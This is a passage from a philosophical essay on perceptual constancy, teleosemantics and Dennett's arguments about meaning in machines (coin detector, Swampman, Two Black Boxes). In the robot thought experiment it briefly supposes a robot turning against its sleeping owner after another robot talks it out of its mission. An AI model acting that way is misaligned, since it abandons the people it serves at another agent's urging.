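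Murray, Boyaci and Kersten (2006), in *The representation of perceived angular size in human primary visual cortex*, tested this with a picture of a hallway containing a sphere at the front or the back. Both spheres spanned 6.5 degrees of visual angle, but perspective made the back one seem farther away, and people judged it to be at least 17% wider. Brain scans of five people showed that the response to the back sphere extended about 20% farther from the centre of V1's map than the response to the front one. Flat discs that really differed in size produced similar differences. When Murray and colleagues replaced the hallway with two converging lines and some faint shading, the illusion weakened and the difference in V1 fell to 9%.

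Activity in V1 therefore didn't match the size of the retinal image exactly, but it was still closer to that than to the size of the object. The viewers had judged angular size, meaning how much of their view each sphere seemed to fill. In a real hallway, a distant ball that filled the same angle as a near one would have to be larger in proportion to its distance, often by much more than 17%. Murray and colleagues think that higher visual areas probably process the scene's depth and send signals back to V1, and that scans may pick up those incoming signals rather than the firing of V1's own cells. *The mechanisms of size constancy*, a review, likewise reports that signals about distance, including some from outside the retina, change V1's responses.

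### Things, media and lenses

Psychologists asked why perception is of distant objects well before philosophers debated the example of the frog. The Austrian psychologist Fritz Heider addressed the question in his essay *Thing and Medium* (1926). In Heider's sense, a stone is a thing because its parts hold together, so pushing one side moves the whole. Light is a medium because each ray has little effect on its neighbours, so light can take on almost any pattern that things impose on it. When many independent rays arrive in an orderly pattern, the thing that reflected them usually explains the order. A creature can therefore predict what will happen next better by tracking stones than by tracking rays.

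The psychologist Egon Brunswik studied how people see constant size despite poor evidence. According to Holway and Boring, he held in 1933 that what we perceive is a compromise between the retinal image and the object. He later compared perception to a lens. A distal property such as distance produces many cues, which spread out like light rays from a point, and the perceiver combines them into a single judgement. Each cue is only correlated with the property, and Brunswik called the strength of this correlation the cue's ecological validity. Because no cue is essential, one can replace another.

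A calculation more recent than Brunswik's model shows why unreliable cues are worth combining. Suppose two cues to the woman's distance have independent errors, typically 1 metre for one and 2 metres for the other. The best weighted average gives the better cue four times the weight of the other, and its typical error is about 0.9 metres, smaller than that of either cue alone. If she is 10 metres away, the estimate of her height will typically be off by about 16 centimetres. Without the better cue, the estimate is less accurate but still of some use. Holway and Boring's observers also lost accuracy in steps as their cues disappeared.

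### Burge's line between sensing and perceiving

The American philosopher Tyler Burge uses constancy to distinguish perception from sensation, and so to decide which creatures represent anything at all. According to a review of his book *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), he holds that a sensation can be neither accurate nor mistaken. Stimulation at the body's surface largely explains a sensation, whereas an explanation of perception has to mention the conditions under which it would be accurate. Burge grants that one can invent accuracy conditions for a plant or a thermostat, but thinks they explain nothing about either.

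Magnetotactic bacteria do not meet this criterion for representation. Farias de Souza Filho's *A Dual Proposal of Minimal Conditions for Intentionality* quotes Burge's argument that biological function, normal surroundings and sensitivity to magnetism already explain everything about them, so calling the magnet's alignment a representation "contributes nothing to explanation". Burge objects that teleosemantics counts far too many states as representations, which is known as the objection of liberality. Kim Sterelny similarly objected that it would make saliva represent food.

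People who think bacteria represent things have a good reply to this argument. Any account that explains representation in other terms, such as function and sensitivity, can be restated without the word "representation", so restating it that way doesn't show that the word is idle. Farias de Souza Filho makes this point and cites Nicholas Shea's view that a critic who argues this way has conceded everything that matters and is disputing only a label. Millikan accepts that bacteria are an extreme case, and says they have intentionality "in the sort of way that zero is a number".

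Farias de Souza Filho nevertheless thinks that Burge is right about the bacteria, and proposes two conditions that a sensory state must meet to be a representation. The first, a success pattern, requires that the creature use the state as a proxy for some external condition and that its behaviour achieve a result when that condition holds. If a monkey's state represents a leopard, the presence or absence of a leopard explains why running saved the monkey or wasted its effort. The second condition is that a constancy mechanism produces the state.

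Farias de Souza Filho uses a hormone to show why success isn't enough for representation. When human blood becomes too concentrated, the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, produces antidiuretic hormone, which makes the kidneys dilute the blood. The hormone serves as a proxy for concentrated blood, and the response succeeds when the blood is concentrated. Yet it seems odd to say that the hormone represents anything. On his account it doesn't, because only one kind of stimulus triggers it.

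His case for constancy resembles Bennett's unity condition. If we say that the monkey represented a leopard each time it fled, we can generalise over its past escapes, predict the next one, and say what it would have done if the light had been different. He doesn't also require variety in behaviour, because a shared result already unites different movements.

A definition of constancy that gives the verdicts he wants is hard to find. The body also releases antidiuretic hormone when blood volume falls sharply, so two different signals, both common in dehydration, lead to the same response. If constancy means only that different stimuli can produce the same state, the hormone seems to represent dehydration. A stricter definition would require the system to use one signal to correct another, as vision corrects visual angle for distance. That would exclude the hormone, but also one of his own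 examples. He credits honeybees with constancy because they can still treat a flower as a source of nectar after its colour or shape changes, but a bee that has learned this about the flower needn't have corrected any signal.

### Schulte and the distality problem

Peter Schulte's *Perceptual representations* (2015) adds constancy to a version of teleosemantics that starts with the producer of a state, as Neander's does, to answer the liberality objection. His *Perceiving the World Outside* (2018) applies constancy to the distality problem.

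On a theory like Neander's, function alone doesn't seem to settle what the toad's visual system represents. The system has the function of activating the T5(2) cells in response to worms, but it does this by responding to worm-shaped patterns on the retina, so it seems to have that function too. As Garson explains in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, Neander's solution relies on information. The pattern carries information about the worm but not vice versa, so the content is the worm. Schulte objects that this can make the content too distant. If insects turned red when they ate potassium, and toads evolved to hunt red insects because they needed potassium, the redness would carry information about the potassium. The toad's state would then represent potassium, although Neander wants perception to represent only surface properties.

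Schulte's own solution relies on the toad's constancy mechanism, which gives the same response to a worm of one size even though the worm's retinal pattern changes with distance. The normal cause of that response is therefore the worm rather than any single pattern. An opponent could suggest that the state represents "this pattern or that one or that one", so Schulte adds that a state represents its most natural normal cause, meaning the least disjunctive one. If two causes are equally natural, the state represents the more immediate one, so the imaginary toads represent a red speck.

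Garson objects that the constancy requirement is a needlessly narrow version of Dretske's appeal to multiple routes, which also covers states that draw on several senses, such as when a kangaroo rat detects a rattlesnake by sight, sound or smell. He also considers the preference for natural causes ad hoc, and unnecessary given Dretske's point about creatures that keep learning new cues. He treats the choice between redness and potassium as a separate problem, since both are properties of the same insect.

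Dretske's version is more general, but his answer to the disjunction depends on learning, whereas Schulte's might work for a creature whose constancies are innate and never change. However, some constancies have a natural proximal cause, which is a problem for Schulte's account. If a viewer's eyes are 1.5 metres above flat ground, the horizon crosses the image of a standing person 1.8 metres tall five-sixths of the way up, whether she is 5, 10 or 50 metres away. The American psychologist James Gibson based much of his theory of perception on features of the light that stay constant in this way. A simple creature could judge height from the horizon without estimating distance. Its internal state would have one natural cause in the light, more immediate than the person's height, so by Schulte's rules the state would be about the light.

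Schulte could reply that human vision doesn't depend on any one feature of this kind. Holway and Boring's observers judged size well in a dark corridor where they could see no horizon. This is a good reply, but it relies on the variety of cues, which Brunswik and Dretske also stressed. So it doesn't solve the distality problem for a constancy mechanism that uses only one cue.

### Cameras, plants and relays

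An engineer could give a robot size constancy with a camera, a rangefinder and the second equation above. If that is enough for perception, even simple machines can perceive. Morgan (2018) argues in *Mindless accuracy* that even digital cameras have constancies in Burge's sense. Many cameras, for example, adjust for the colour of the light so that a sheet of paper comes out white both at noon and under a lamp.

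Morgan also argues that biologists explain some plant behaviour by the accuracy of the plants' internal clocks. *Lavatera* turns its leaves overnight to face the place where the sun will rise, and *Arabidopsis* prepares its chemical defences for the time of day when insects are most likely to attack. The clock is set by light and warmth but keeps running in the dark. If the clock is wrong, *Lavatera*'s leaves face the wrong way at dawn. Accuracy seems to matter to this explanation in the way Burge thought it couldn't for a plant. Morgan doesn't conclude that plants have minds. He thinks that accuracy conditions are common in nature, and that it is better to look for distinctively mental representation in the mechanisms that combine several senses into a single spatial view of the world, available to the whole creature.

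If Morgan is right, constancy isn't a reliable sign of a mind. It isn't necessary for content in general either, since the belief that London is crowded need not come from a constancy mechanism. Farias de Souza Filho (2023) avoids this difficulty by limiting his conditions to the simplest sensory states, and argues in *Can Constancy Mechanisms Draw the Limits of Intentionality?* that even there the constancy requirement faces serious problems. Burge's distinction may still separate perception from simpler kinds of sensing, but that would leave open whether the simpler kinds also have content, as Ganson and Millikan believe.

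William Ramsey argues in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) that many of the states scientists call representations, including cells that detect particular features, are only relays, like the firing pin in a gun. The pin's movement reliably follows the pull of the trigger, and its function is to connect the pull with the shot, but nobody thinks it represents the pull. The same worry applies to detectors with constancy mechanisms, because making a relay more selective about what sets it off doesn't turn it into a representation.

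Ramsey holds that a representation must serve as a stand-in for something, as a map does for a traveller planning a route. Morgan applies a similar test to the bacterium, whose magnet works "by pulling, not modeling". The case for calling the magnet a representation would be stronger if it could turn freely inside the cell and some mechanism detected its direction and steered accordingly.

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives a reason to be less strict. He argues that even when neuroscientists can identify the neural causes of a movement, they can't understand why that activity produces this kind of behaviour unless they connect it with things in the environment that the creature reacts to and acts on. This is a good reason to mention leopards when we explain a monkey's brain. Ramsey could accept this and still deny that the brain state is a representation, because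 we also have to mention the trigger to explain what a firing pin is for, and the firing pin doesn't represent the trigger.

Human size perception meets Ramsey's standard better than most detectors do. Holway and Boring's observers had no fixed response to a disc 25 inches across. They had to remember how large it looked, turn to the other disc and compare the two, and the same impression of size could have helped them decide whether the disc would fit through a doorway. A toad's T5(2) cells also have size constancy, but their firing leads fairly directly to a turn towards the prey. By Ramsey's standard they may be relays, no matter how accurately they track the prey's size.

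## A coin detector moved to Panama

By Ramsey's standard, the coin detector in a vending machine is only a relay, like the firing pin in a gun, but Dennett built one of his best-known arguments about content around one. A coin detector is a more useful example than a frog because we know who made it and what they wanted it for.

The detector in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* belongs to an American soft-drink machine. When someone inserts a quarter, the detector goes into a state Dennett calls Q, and the machine accepts the coin. Q means, roughly, that a genuine US quarter is here now. Slugs, which are worthless metal discs, also put the detector into Q if they have the right size, weight and metal. They do so by the same physical laws as quarters, so the causes of Q don't show that it means "quarter" and not "quarter or slug". Dennett says only the shared intention of the people who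 design, build, own and use the machine makes it a quarter detector. They could pay for a detector that accepts fewer slugs, but it isn't worth the money while slugs are rare.

American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboa coins dated 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters. The designs differ, but a standard vending machine can't tell the two coins apart. Suppose a Panamanian company installs the American machine to sell drinks for quarter-balboas. The detector works exactly as before, but accepting a US quarter now counts as a mistake and accepting a quarter-balboa no longer does.

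| What the detector accepts | In the United States | In its new job in Panama |
|---|---|---|
| US quarter | Correct | Mistake |
| Quarter-balboa | Mistake | Correct |
| Slug | Mistake | Mistake |

### The first day

After ten years of use in the United States, the detector is moved to Panama, where it accepts a quarter-balboa on its first day. It might have correctly detected a quarter-balboa, or it might have mistaken the coin for a quarter. Opening the machine wouldn't show which, because nothing inside distinguishes it from a detector that the Panamanian government had ordered specially for quarter-balboas.

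Dennett answers, in a view he also credits to Millikan, that what the machine's acceptance of a coin means depends on why the machine is there. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, detecting them is already its function, and its first acceptance is correct even if nobody reset the counter. If the machine reached Panama by mistake, its first acceptance means nothing, but later ones can mean "quarter-balboa" as soon as someone in a position to use the machine sees that it is useful for detecting quarter-balboas.

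The machine could always have accepted balboas, and it could also have held a door open, but neither ability explained why it stood in an American shop. The franchise holder's choice matters because it makes the ability to accept balboas the reason the machine is in Panama. This is another case of selected function, in which a person does the selecting.

Later in the essay Dennett is less confident that a choice can settle the matter. The franchise holder may be a fool, he says, and the choice also needs interpreting. Someone who tries to make a pocket watch may produce a useless watch that is a superb paperweight, and Dennett would rather judge its function by what it does well than by what its maker wanted. But that test doesn't help on the first day in Panama, because the detector works equally well with both coins, so his earlier appeal to the franchise holder's choice works better there.

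### Borrowed meaning

When Dennett proposed this example in a discussion of misrepresentation, Jerry Fodor immediately called it irrelevant. Fodor said John Searle was right that artefacts have only derived intentionality, meaning that they are about things only because of their makers or users. Dennett and Haugeland illustrate the idea with the printed sentence "Napoleon was exiled to Elba". The ink is about Napoleon only because people with beliefs about Napoleon use such marks to communicate. Those beliefs are supposed to have original intentionality, which they do not get from anyone. Otherwise, it seems, the ink's meaning would have no source.

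Dretske agreed with Searle and Fodor that a chess computer has states about positions on the board only because we built it to play and we interpret what it does. He argued that if a machine's symbols have no meaning apart from our purposes, their meaning is irrelevant to what the machine is doing when it manipulates them. He thought even the most sophisticated computers of the 1980s lacked something essential to a rational agent.

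Dennett thinks we are in the same position as the detector. He imagines Jones carried off to a planet that has no horses but has schmorses, which look just like horses but are a different kind of animal. Jones sees one and thinks, "There's a horse." People who believe in original intentionality hold that there is a fact about what Jones believes. Either he falsely believes that he sees a horse, or he truly believes that he sees a schmorse, or perhaps the journey has left him with neither belief. Dennett thinks this question is like the one about the detector's first day, and that only Jones's history and present role could answer it.

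The detector's state came to mean something new without any change inside the machine. If our thoughts get their content in a similar way, introspection can't guarantee that we know what they mean. Many people resist this conclusion because they seem to know directly what they mean. Saul Kripke, whom Dennett quotes, finds it bizarre to suppose that he could have only indirect evidence that he means *plus* by "plus". Dennett accepts the conclusion, along with the indeterminacy he finds in the frog.

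### The robot and the sleeper

To challenge the distinction, Dennett considers a much more capable machine. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way to live that long is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. You can't count on your descendants to look after it, and if you leave it in one place, someone may build a motorway there. So you put the capsule inside a giant robot that can find energy and move away from danger.

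You will be asleep, so the robot has to make its own plans. Other people may build similar robots, and yours must be able to compete or ally with them. It will monitor its own states and have opinions about what they mean. Dennett expects it to do well in a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell through conversation whether it is a machine or a person. It may even turn against your interests, for example if another robot talks it into giving up its mission.

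According to the doctrine of original intentionality, all the robot's plans and opinions have only the content that they owe to you. But the biologist Richard Dawkins describes animals, including people, as "survival machines" for their genes. Our interests can diverge from those of our genes, just as the robot's can diverge from yours, but we wouldn't exist if our ancestors' bodies hadn't preserved those genes. Dennett concludes that if the robot's intentionality is derived, ours is too. The argument has two premises:

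1. The robot has only derived intentionality, because a builder designed it to serve a purpose.
2. Natural selection designed us to serve a purpose, in whatever sense of "design" and "purpose" matters to the first premise.

Dennett takes the first premise from his opponents. They can avoid his conclusion by rejecting that premise and accepting that a robot could have original intentionality, but they would then lose the distinction they wanted to draw between people and machines. The second premise is more doubtful in itself.

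### Selection without a mind

The robot could borrow content from the sleeper, who had thoughts about energy and danger before building it, but natural selection has no thoughts. Dennett says at one point that we derive our intentionality from our genes, but then adds that genes can't represent anything and merely benefit from the design. Natural selection does the designing, and he says that process involves "no representation at all".

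Dennett's defence is that natural selection can favour a design for one reason and not another without representing the reason. One of his examples is an enzyme that distinguishes between similar amino acids when a cell builds proteins. It makes only about one error in 3,000 because it corrects its own mistakes. The philosopher Alexander Rosenberg objected that the example lacks a mark of real intentionality. The woman's hope about Jones was not a hope about the Mad Strangler, but an enzyme that removes a molecule removes it however the molecule is described. Dennett agrees about the enzyme, but replies that the description matters in explaining why it has this ability. Selection favoured the ability because the molecules the enzyme removed were errors, whatever else was true of them.

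The reply shows how a process without a mind can set a standard of correctness. The franchise holder set one by choosing the detector for its ability to detect balboas, which made that ability the reason the detector was there. Natural selection can also make an ability the reason something is there. This doesn't mean that natural selection has content to pass on, and Dennett doesn't need it to have any if function is enough for content.

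But then "derived" means something different in the two halves of Dennett's argument. The robot gets its content from someone whose thoughts already had content, while we get ours from a process that has none. An opponent could accept all of Dennett's biology and still call human intentionality original, since we didn't get it from anyone who meant anything. Dennett says that if anything deserves to be called original, it is natural selection, and he is pleased that our intentionality ultimately comes from something "blind and unrepresenting". The dispute is therefore partly about how to use the word "original". His argument does show that being designed doesn't prevent a thing from having content of its own.

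Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, doubts that natural selection can do even this much. His first objection draws on Elliott Sober's view that selection only eliminates. Suppose an animal has two offspring, and only one has a useful new trait. The one without it dies, and the other passes the trait on to a daughter. She has the trait because of a mutation and inheritance, and would have had it even if her uncle had lived.

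Karen Neander answers that selection can help to explain traits when it builds on earlier selection. An eye takes many steps to evolve, and when selection spreads the first step through a population, the second can occur in many more animals. A long series of deaths like the uncle's can therefore help to explain why there are eyes, even if his death alone explains nothing about his niece. Nanay regards the dispute as unsettled, and notes that Dennett only needs to explain why a trait is present in a population, not why one individual has it.

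Nanay's second objection applies even if Neander is right. A corkscrew's design explains its function because the design was for that corkscrew, or for a type it belongs to. But selection acted on my ancestors' hearts, so to explain the function of my heart, we need to say what makes it the same type of thing as theirs. We can't use shape, because a malformed heart is still a heart. If we define hearts as the organs whose function is to pump blood, we assume what we set out to explain. Common descent includes too much, since an eagle's wing descends from the foreleg of an ancient amphibian but is not a foreleg. We could count only recent ancestors, but Nanay thinks we can't say how recent they must be without mentioning function again.

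Dennett's side can reply that facts about past selection are enough to fix the limit. We can trace the copying back from my heart and stop where selection for pumping blood began. For the eagle's wing, we stop where selection for flight began. We can do both without assuming that the present organ has a function. Some cases will be unclear, such as a limb halfway between a leg and a wing, but Dennett would expect the function to be unclear in these same cases.

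### Dretske's concession

In response to the robot, Dretske granted that people could "create an artifact that acquired original intentionality", but said it couldn't have any when it was created. The functions that engineers give the robot's states are only assigned, however well they foresee its surroundings. But once the robot has learned from those surroundings, some of its states may have functions that nobody assigned.

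Suppose the robot learns that a low hum usually comes from a power line where it can recharge. Its builder never thought of hums. The state that the hum produces now has the function of indicating power, which it acquired through the robot's own successes and failures. On Dretske's view, this state could have original intentionality, even though the robot is an artefact.

This is a large concession, because original intentionality now depends on whether a thing learned its response or had it from the start, not on whether it is an organism or a machine. This has some odd results. If engineers had foreseen the hum and wired the same connection into a second robot, the two robots would respond to hums in exactly the same way, for the same useful purpose, but only the first could have original intentionality. His denial of innate beliefs already drew the same distinction among animals.

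Dennett replies that species also acquire their innate mechanisms by trial and error, only over many generations. If a lifetime of learning can give a state its function, so can the history of a species. Dretske can't easily object that natural selection has no mind, because learning by association doesn't need anyone to direct it either. The same question will come up about functions that a neural network acquires in training.

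### Swampman

All these accounts make content depend on a history of selection, learning or choice by a purchaser. In 1987, Donald Davidson described a creature with no such history. In his thought experiment, lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby. By coincidence, it also turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, goes to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy, and no one can tell the difference.

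Davidson argued that Swampman has no thoughts because he has never learned anything. Millikan recalls in *On Swampkinds* (1996) that she had said the same about a similar double in 1984, but mainly because it had no evolutionary history. Many people find this conclusion incredible. Papineau's *Swampman, Teleosemantics and Kind Essences* (2022) sets out their objection that representation surely depends on how a system is now, not on where it came from.

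An example in Lalor's (1998) *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* gives the denial some support. Lalor imagines having a heart attack at the moment when a double with the same blocked artery appears. Lalor's heart is failing at the function it was selected for, but the double's isn't, because it has no history of selection that would make pumping its function. On a functional account, the same is true of the states in the double's brain. They have no standard to fall short of, so they can't be wrong, and states that can't be wrong have no content.

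Millikan argues that human standards don't apply to Swampman, even though his heart and brain are built like a human's, because he isn't human. Studying some people can tell us about others because we have copied genes from common ancestors, and selection has kept removing harmful changes. Swampman resembles Davidson because they have the same internal structure. Examining Swampman, unlike examining you, would therefore tell you that Davidson speaks French with an accent. But Swampman doesn't share the ancestry that makes you and Davidson alike. Millikan says he isn't even tall or short, because people are tall or short relative to their kind, and Swampman doesn't belong to one.

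Other defenders of history give the Swampman example little weight. Papineau, in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*, treats teleosemantics as a scientific reduction, a claim about what representation turns out to be and not an analysis of what we mean by the word. If so, the fact that we can imagine a creature that represents things without a history would be no more of an objection than the fact that we can imagine water that isn't H₂O. Dennett (1994), in *Get Real*, compares Swampman to a shark born to a cow. He also imagines asking physicists whether they would call something a magnet if it attracted iron but had none of the internal alignment found in magnets. He says they would worry less about what to call it than about whether their whole understanding of magnetism was wrong.

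These replies defend the theory as an account of real creatures, but they don't explain why history should matter. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that the Swampman objection can't be dismissed just because Swampman is fictional, and offers a similar objection that relies only on real organisms.

### What Swampman would do

The alternative is to base content on present dispositions. On Lalor's reading, Fodor holds a view of this kind and requires only lawful connections between a creature and the things around it. Swampman is disposed to react to Davidson's wife when he sees her or hears her voice, so on this view his thoughts can be about her from the first moment.

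Millikan argues that dispositions alone can't settle what a thought is about. Swampman's actual encounters are a poor guide, because he may never meet some of the things he seems to think about, and he may mistake his wife's sister Elise for his wife in the garden. So we have to ask how he would react in circumstances that don't arise. But if we allow every possible circumstance, he would also react to a lookalike in Australia as he does to his wife, fail to recognise his wife in a good enough disguise, and think "rabbit" when he saw the mechanical rabbits at Disneyland.

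If only normal conditions count, we have to specify whom they are normal for. Conditions that are normal for people in general include visits to Disneyland, so they need narrowing down. A person's own past could help. For instance, a botanist has learned to tell beeches from elms in good light, and we can judge the botanist's mistakes by that training. Swampman has no such past, and his dispositions also leave open whose standards he should follow. Lalor imagines him appearing in a city where two cultures draw the lines between colours in different places. Swampman uses "red" as one culture does and "green" as the other does, and he is unsure where blue ends, so nothing about him yet shows which uses are correct.

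A coin detector made by lightning would raise the same difficulty in a simpler form. It would be disposed to accept US quarters, quarter-balboas and certain slugs, and nothing in those dispositions would make accepting any of them a mistake. Fodor's asymmetric dependence wouldn't help, because the detector's responses to quarters and slugs are symmetrical, like the frog's responses to flies and pellets.

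### Content that starts later

Some philosophers agree that Swampman begins without content but think that he soon acquires it. Landau and Keren (2026) explain in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that, for Nicholas Shea, Swampman's states have no settled content at first but can acquire it as he interacts with his surroundings, learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success and failure. Because evolution is only one of the processes that can supply the functions that content requires, Landau and Keren think Shea's view could also apply to artificial systems.

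Lalor thinks that states can acquire content much faster. Suppose he is about to wave away a fly when his double appears, and both begin to move their hands. If there is also a fly near the double, what the double sees will keep his hand moving, and if there isn't, he will stop. Once this feedback begins, Lalor says, the states that control the double's hand persist for a reason, and they are about the fly. The double doesn't need a long period of trial and error first, just as someone who succeeds in riding a bicycle at the first attempt is already riding it.

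Lalor's account is attractive because it requires a real connection with the world rather than a particular kind of past. But a single success seems too little to fix a standard. Suppose the first thing in front of the double is a drifting seed that looks like a fly. He waves at it, the seed moves away, and the feedback is as good as a fly would have given. Lalor would have to say either that the state is now about seeds, or that it was already about flies and the double has made a mistake. The first answer makes the content depend on what happened to drift past, and the second requires a standard that existed before the feedback began.

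Shea's slower route handles the seed better. If waving at flies keeps saving the double from bites, and waving at seeds never does him any good, that difference gradually gives the state a function it can fail to perform. Until then, he is like the coin detector that reached Panama by accident and accepts its first quarter-balboa before anyone has found a use for the detector there.

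## Two computers that track truth in English

The coin detector can sort coins because quarters are alike in size, weight and metal. Dennett's (1992) fable *Two Black Boxes* describes a machine that sorts its inputs just as reliably, although nobody can find a physical feature that the inputs in each group share.

In the fable, a long copper wire joins two large black boxes. Box A has two buttons, *a* and *b*, and box B has a red, a green and an amber light. Scientists find that pressing *a* always makes the red light flash and pressing *b* always makes the green light flash. The amber light stays off through a few billion trials. Cutting the wire stops the effects, but shielding the boxes from each other doesn't, so the influence must travel through the wire. The scientists expect a simple signal, perhaps one pulse for *a* and two for *b*.

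When the scientists tap the wire, they find that each press sends a different string of 10,000 bits. They open box B and find a supercomputer with a huge program and database. They can follow any string through a few billion operations to the 1 that lights the red lamp or the 0 that lights the green one, and they understand every step. Then they disconnect box A and send strings of their own. An exact copy of a string that lit the red lamp lights it again, but changing even one bit nearly always produces amber, and so does sending a random string. They can find out what colour a new string will produce only by running it through box B or working through B's program by hand.

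Box A contains another supercomputer, of a different make and running a different program. When someone presses a button, the computer selects which subroutines to run based on the reading of a fast internal clock, so the strings don't repeat. The scientists can now trace every run from the button to the light, but they still can't say what the red strings have in common. They also notice that about once in a billion trials, *a* produces a green string or *b* produces a red one.

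Finally the builders, Al and Bo, explain the boxes. Each had spent years filling a database with truths about baseball, weather, animals and history, and had added a program that deduces further truths from these. Both grew bored and decided to make a philosophical toy. When someone presses *a*, box A picks a statement that is true according to its database, translates it into English and sends it in ASCII, a standard code for letters. When someone presses *b*, it sends a statement that is false according to its database. Box B translates the sentence into its own code and checks it against its own database. A red light means "true", green means "false", and amber means that the string isn't a well-formed English sentence.

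After that, anyone can write red strings, such as "Whales don't fly", or green ones, such as "New York is the capital of Spain". They can also see why amber strings are so common. At eight bits per character, 10,000 bits hold 1,250 characters. Even if English allowed four choices at every character, which is generous, only 2^2,500 of the 2^10,000 possible strings would be English, or fewer than one in 10^2,257.

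### What box B responds to

In ASCII, the codes for the capital letters B and C differ by one bit. Flipping that bit turns "Bats can fly" into "Cats can fly" and changes box B's response from red to green. "Whales don't fly" differs from "Bats can fly" in length and most of its letters, but box B responds to both in the same way. Box B therefore fits Dennett's formula when the significance is nonnatural meaning, because its response changes when the string changes from true to false and stays the same when the wording changes without affecting the truth. Researchers have since looked for states in language models that respond to truth in a similar way.

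A red string from box A also has something close to natural meaning, because it is excellent evidence that somebody pressed *a*. When a scientist types the same string by hand, it is no longer evidence of that, but it still means that whales don't fly, and box B still flashes red.

In one of their tricks, the philosophers in the fable send box B a sentence stating that the box has received that sentence fewer than 101 times. Box B flashes red the first hundred times and green from then on. The bits are the same each time, so no test of the string alone could give the right colour every time. Box B can get the colour right because it keeps a copy of every input, and so has a physical record of how many times the sentence has arrived.

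Dennett's example of a monitor who must intercept death threats makes a similar point about a person. "I'll kill you" may be a joke between sisters, while "Your son walks home alone on Thursdays, doesn't he?" may be a threat. No physical test of the message separates threats from the rest, since threats need not share a word, a length or even a language. The monitor has to work out what the sender means, which may require knowing who the sender is and what has happened between sender and recipient. But his brain is still a syntactic engine, and a threat in a private code could get past him.

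### Why the scientists needed the builders

The scientists know every physical fact about each run before Al and Bo arrive, so they don't need talk of meaning to fill gaps in their knowledge of the circuits. Such talk can help them only by bringing out a pattern that the physical account misses, which is how Bennett thinks talk of beliefs and goals helps us understand animals.

Dennett accepts that a physical description of all the red strings exists, but he calls it "godforsaken and utterly inscrutable" and says it can't replace the semantic one as a compact way to explain the pattern and generate new examples. In his reply to critics, he makes the same concession about biology, where a huge but finite list of conditions from subatomic physics would in principle be exactly as predictive as "is a herbivore". We don't conclude from this that herbivores are unreal, or that the list would explain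 what they have in common. Dennett also imagines "super-Laplaceans", who can calculate everything that will happen from the physical details. He says they would see at once that *a* leads to red, but couldn't explain why without adopting the intentional stance.

That may underestimate the super-Laplaceans. They need not rely on a list of strings, because the two programs are finite. They might prove from the programs that, for nearly every reading of the clock, pressing *a* ends in a red flash. The proof would be extremely long, but it wouldn't need the word "true", and it is hard to deny that it would explain something.

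The super-Laplaceans' proof would apply only to these two boxes, however. Suppose a third builder, working in Finnish on another make of computer, has also filled a database with truths and taught it to read English. Anyone who knows what the strings say will expect, without looking inside the new box, that *a* will produce red there too. The super-Laplaceans would need another proof. The semantic description is brief, but a better argument for it is that it also applies to machines whose insides have nothing in common with box B's.

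Dennett adds that the same lesson applies to hearing the English sound "r" and to seeing colours, since it is very hard to say what all the sounds we hear as "r", or all red things, have in common physically. These examples make the fable less peculiar, but they also show that the lack of a physical description isn't a sign of meaning, since a tomato's redness doesn't mean anything. The case for meaning in the boxes has to rest on the fact that the successful description mentions whether sentences are true.

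### The philosophers in the fable object

Some of the fable's philosophers object that red isn't exactly truth in English. Some English truths would take millions of bits to write down, and Al and Bo entered some common beliefs that have since turned out to be false. A more careful definition is that a red string is a fairly short English expression of something that box B "believes", where nearly all its beliefs are true. Other philosophers find exceptions to this too, but Al and Bo reply that nobody has a better candidate.

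The correction matters more than Al and Bo allow, because it suggests that agreement between the boxes explains the regularity, even when they agree on something false. If both men had copied their entries from the same unreliable encyclopedia, box A would send the encyclopedia's errors, box B would accept them, and *a* would still lead to red. In the fable the men worked separately, and truth helps to explain why their databases agree, since two people trying to record the capital of Spain will probably both write "Madrid". But the explanation is semantic in both cases, because the machines use different programs and codes and their entries agree only in meaning. The rare exceptions are presumably cases where the databases disagree and one of the boxes is wrong.

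Other philosophers accept that red strings cause red flashes but say that redness must be a very complicated syntactic property that only imitates a semantic one. They don't say which property it is, or how young children can recognise examples of it so easily. Al and Bo ask what these philosophers would have said if they had found Al and Bo hiding in the boxes and following the same scheme. The philosophers would presumably have agreed that the operative property was truth, or at least what Al and Bo believed to be true. But Bo's brain is also a syntactic engine, so the strings that make him turn on the red light would also share a syntactic property, one just as hard to identify.

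This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a syntactic description excludes a semantic one. If it did, Bo would have no beliefs either, and some of the fable's philosophers do conclude that content doesn't exist. But the answer doesn't show that Bo and box B are alike in every way that matters. Bo can use his belief about the capital of Spain to book a flight, whereas box B only flashes a light. Box B also has no prospects, so it can't meet the requirement in Dennett's formula that a creature use its responses in ways that tend to improve its prospects.

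That gives some support to the philosophers who say that the boxes have only derived intentionality, and that the meaning really belongs to Al and Bo, who built the databases as models of their own beliefs. Dennett and Haugeland discuss a similar machine, a computerised encyclopedia that answers typed questions, and call the idea that it is only our tool persuasive but "not really an argument". The objection about derived intentionality doesn't affect the case for semantic description, since we can't explain the lights without mentioning what the strings mean, whoever that meaning belongs to. Not every string's meaning can be a copy of something Al once thought, because Box A deduces new sentences, and Al may never have considered whether three times four is two less than two times seven.

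The blogger rsbakker (2016), in *Dennett's Black Boxes (Or, Meaning Naturalized)*, objects that the builders' explanation works only because they share a language and a way of life with the scientists. If Al and Bo had been aliens, the scientists would have had to decipher them too. Knowing that red means "true" lets people connect the boxes to practices they already understand, but rsbakker thinks it doesn't explain how machinery can mean anything.

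Both points are fair, and the second is about a real gap in the fable, which takes the meaning of English for granted. But the pattern would exist even if the scientists lacked the shared background they need to discover it. Two alien boxes whose makers had independently recorded the same truths would agree just as reliably, even if no human ever learned why.

### Does the meaning do anything?

The fable began as an impromptu reply to a talk the philosopher Jaegwon Kim gave at Harvard in 1990. Dennett also uses it to answer critics who say his theory makes content epiphenomenal, meaning that content accompanies the causes of behaviour but causes nothing itself. If the physical form of a string is enough to turn on the red light, the string's truth seems to make no causal difference.

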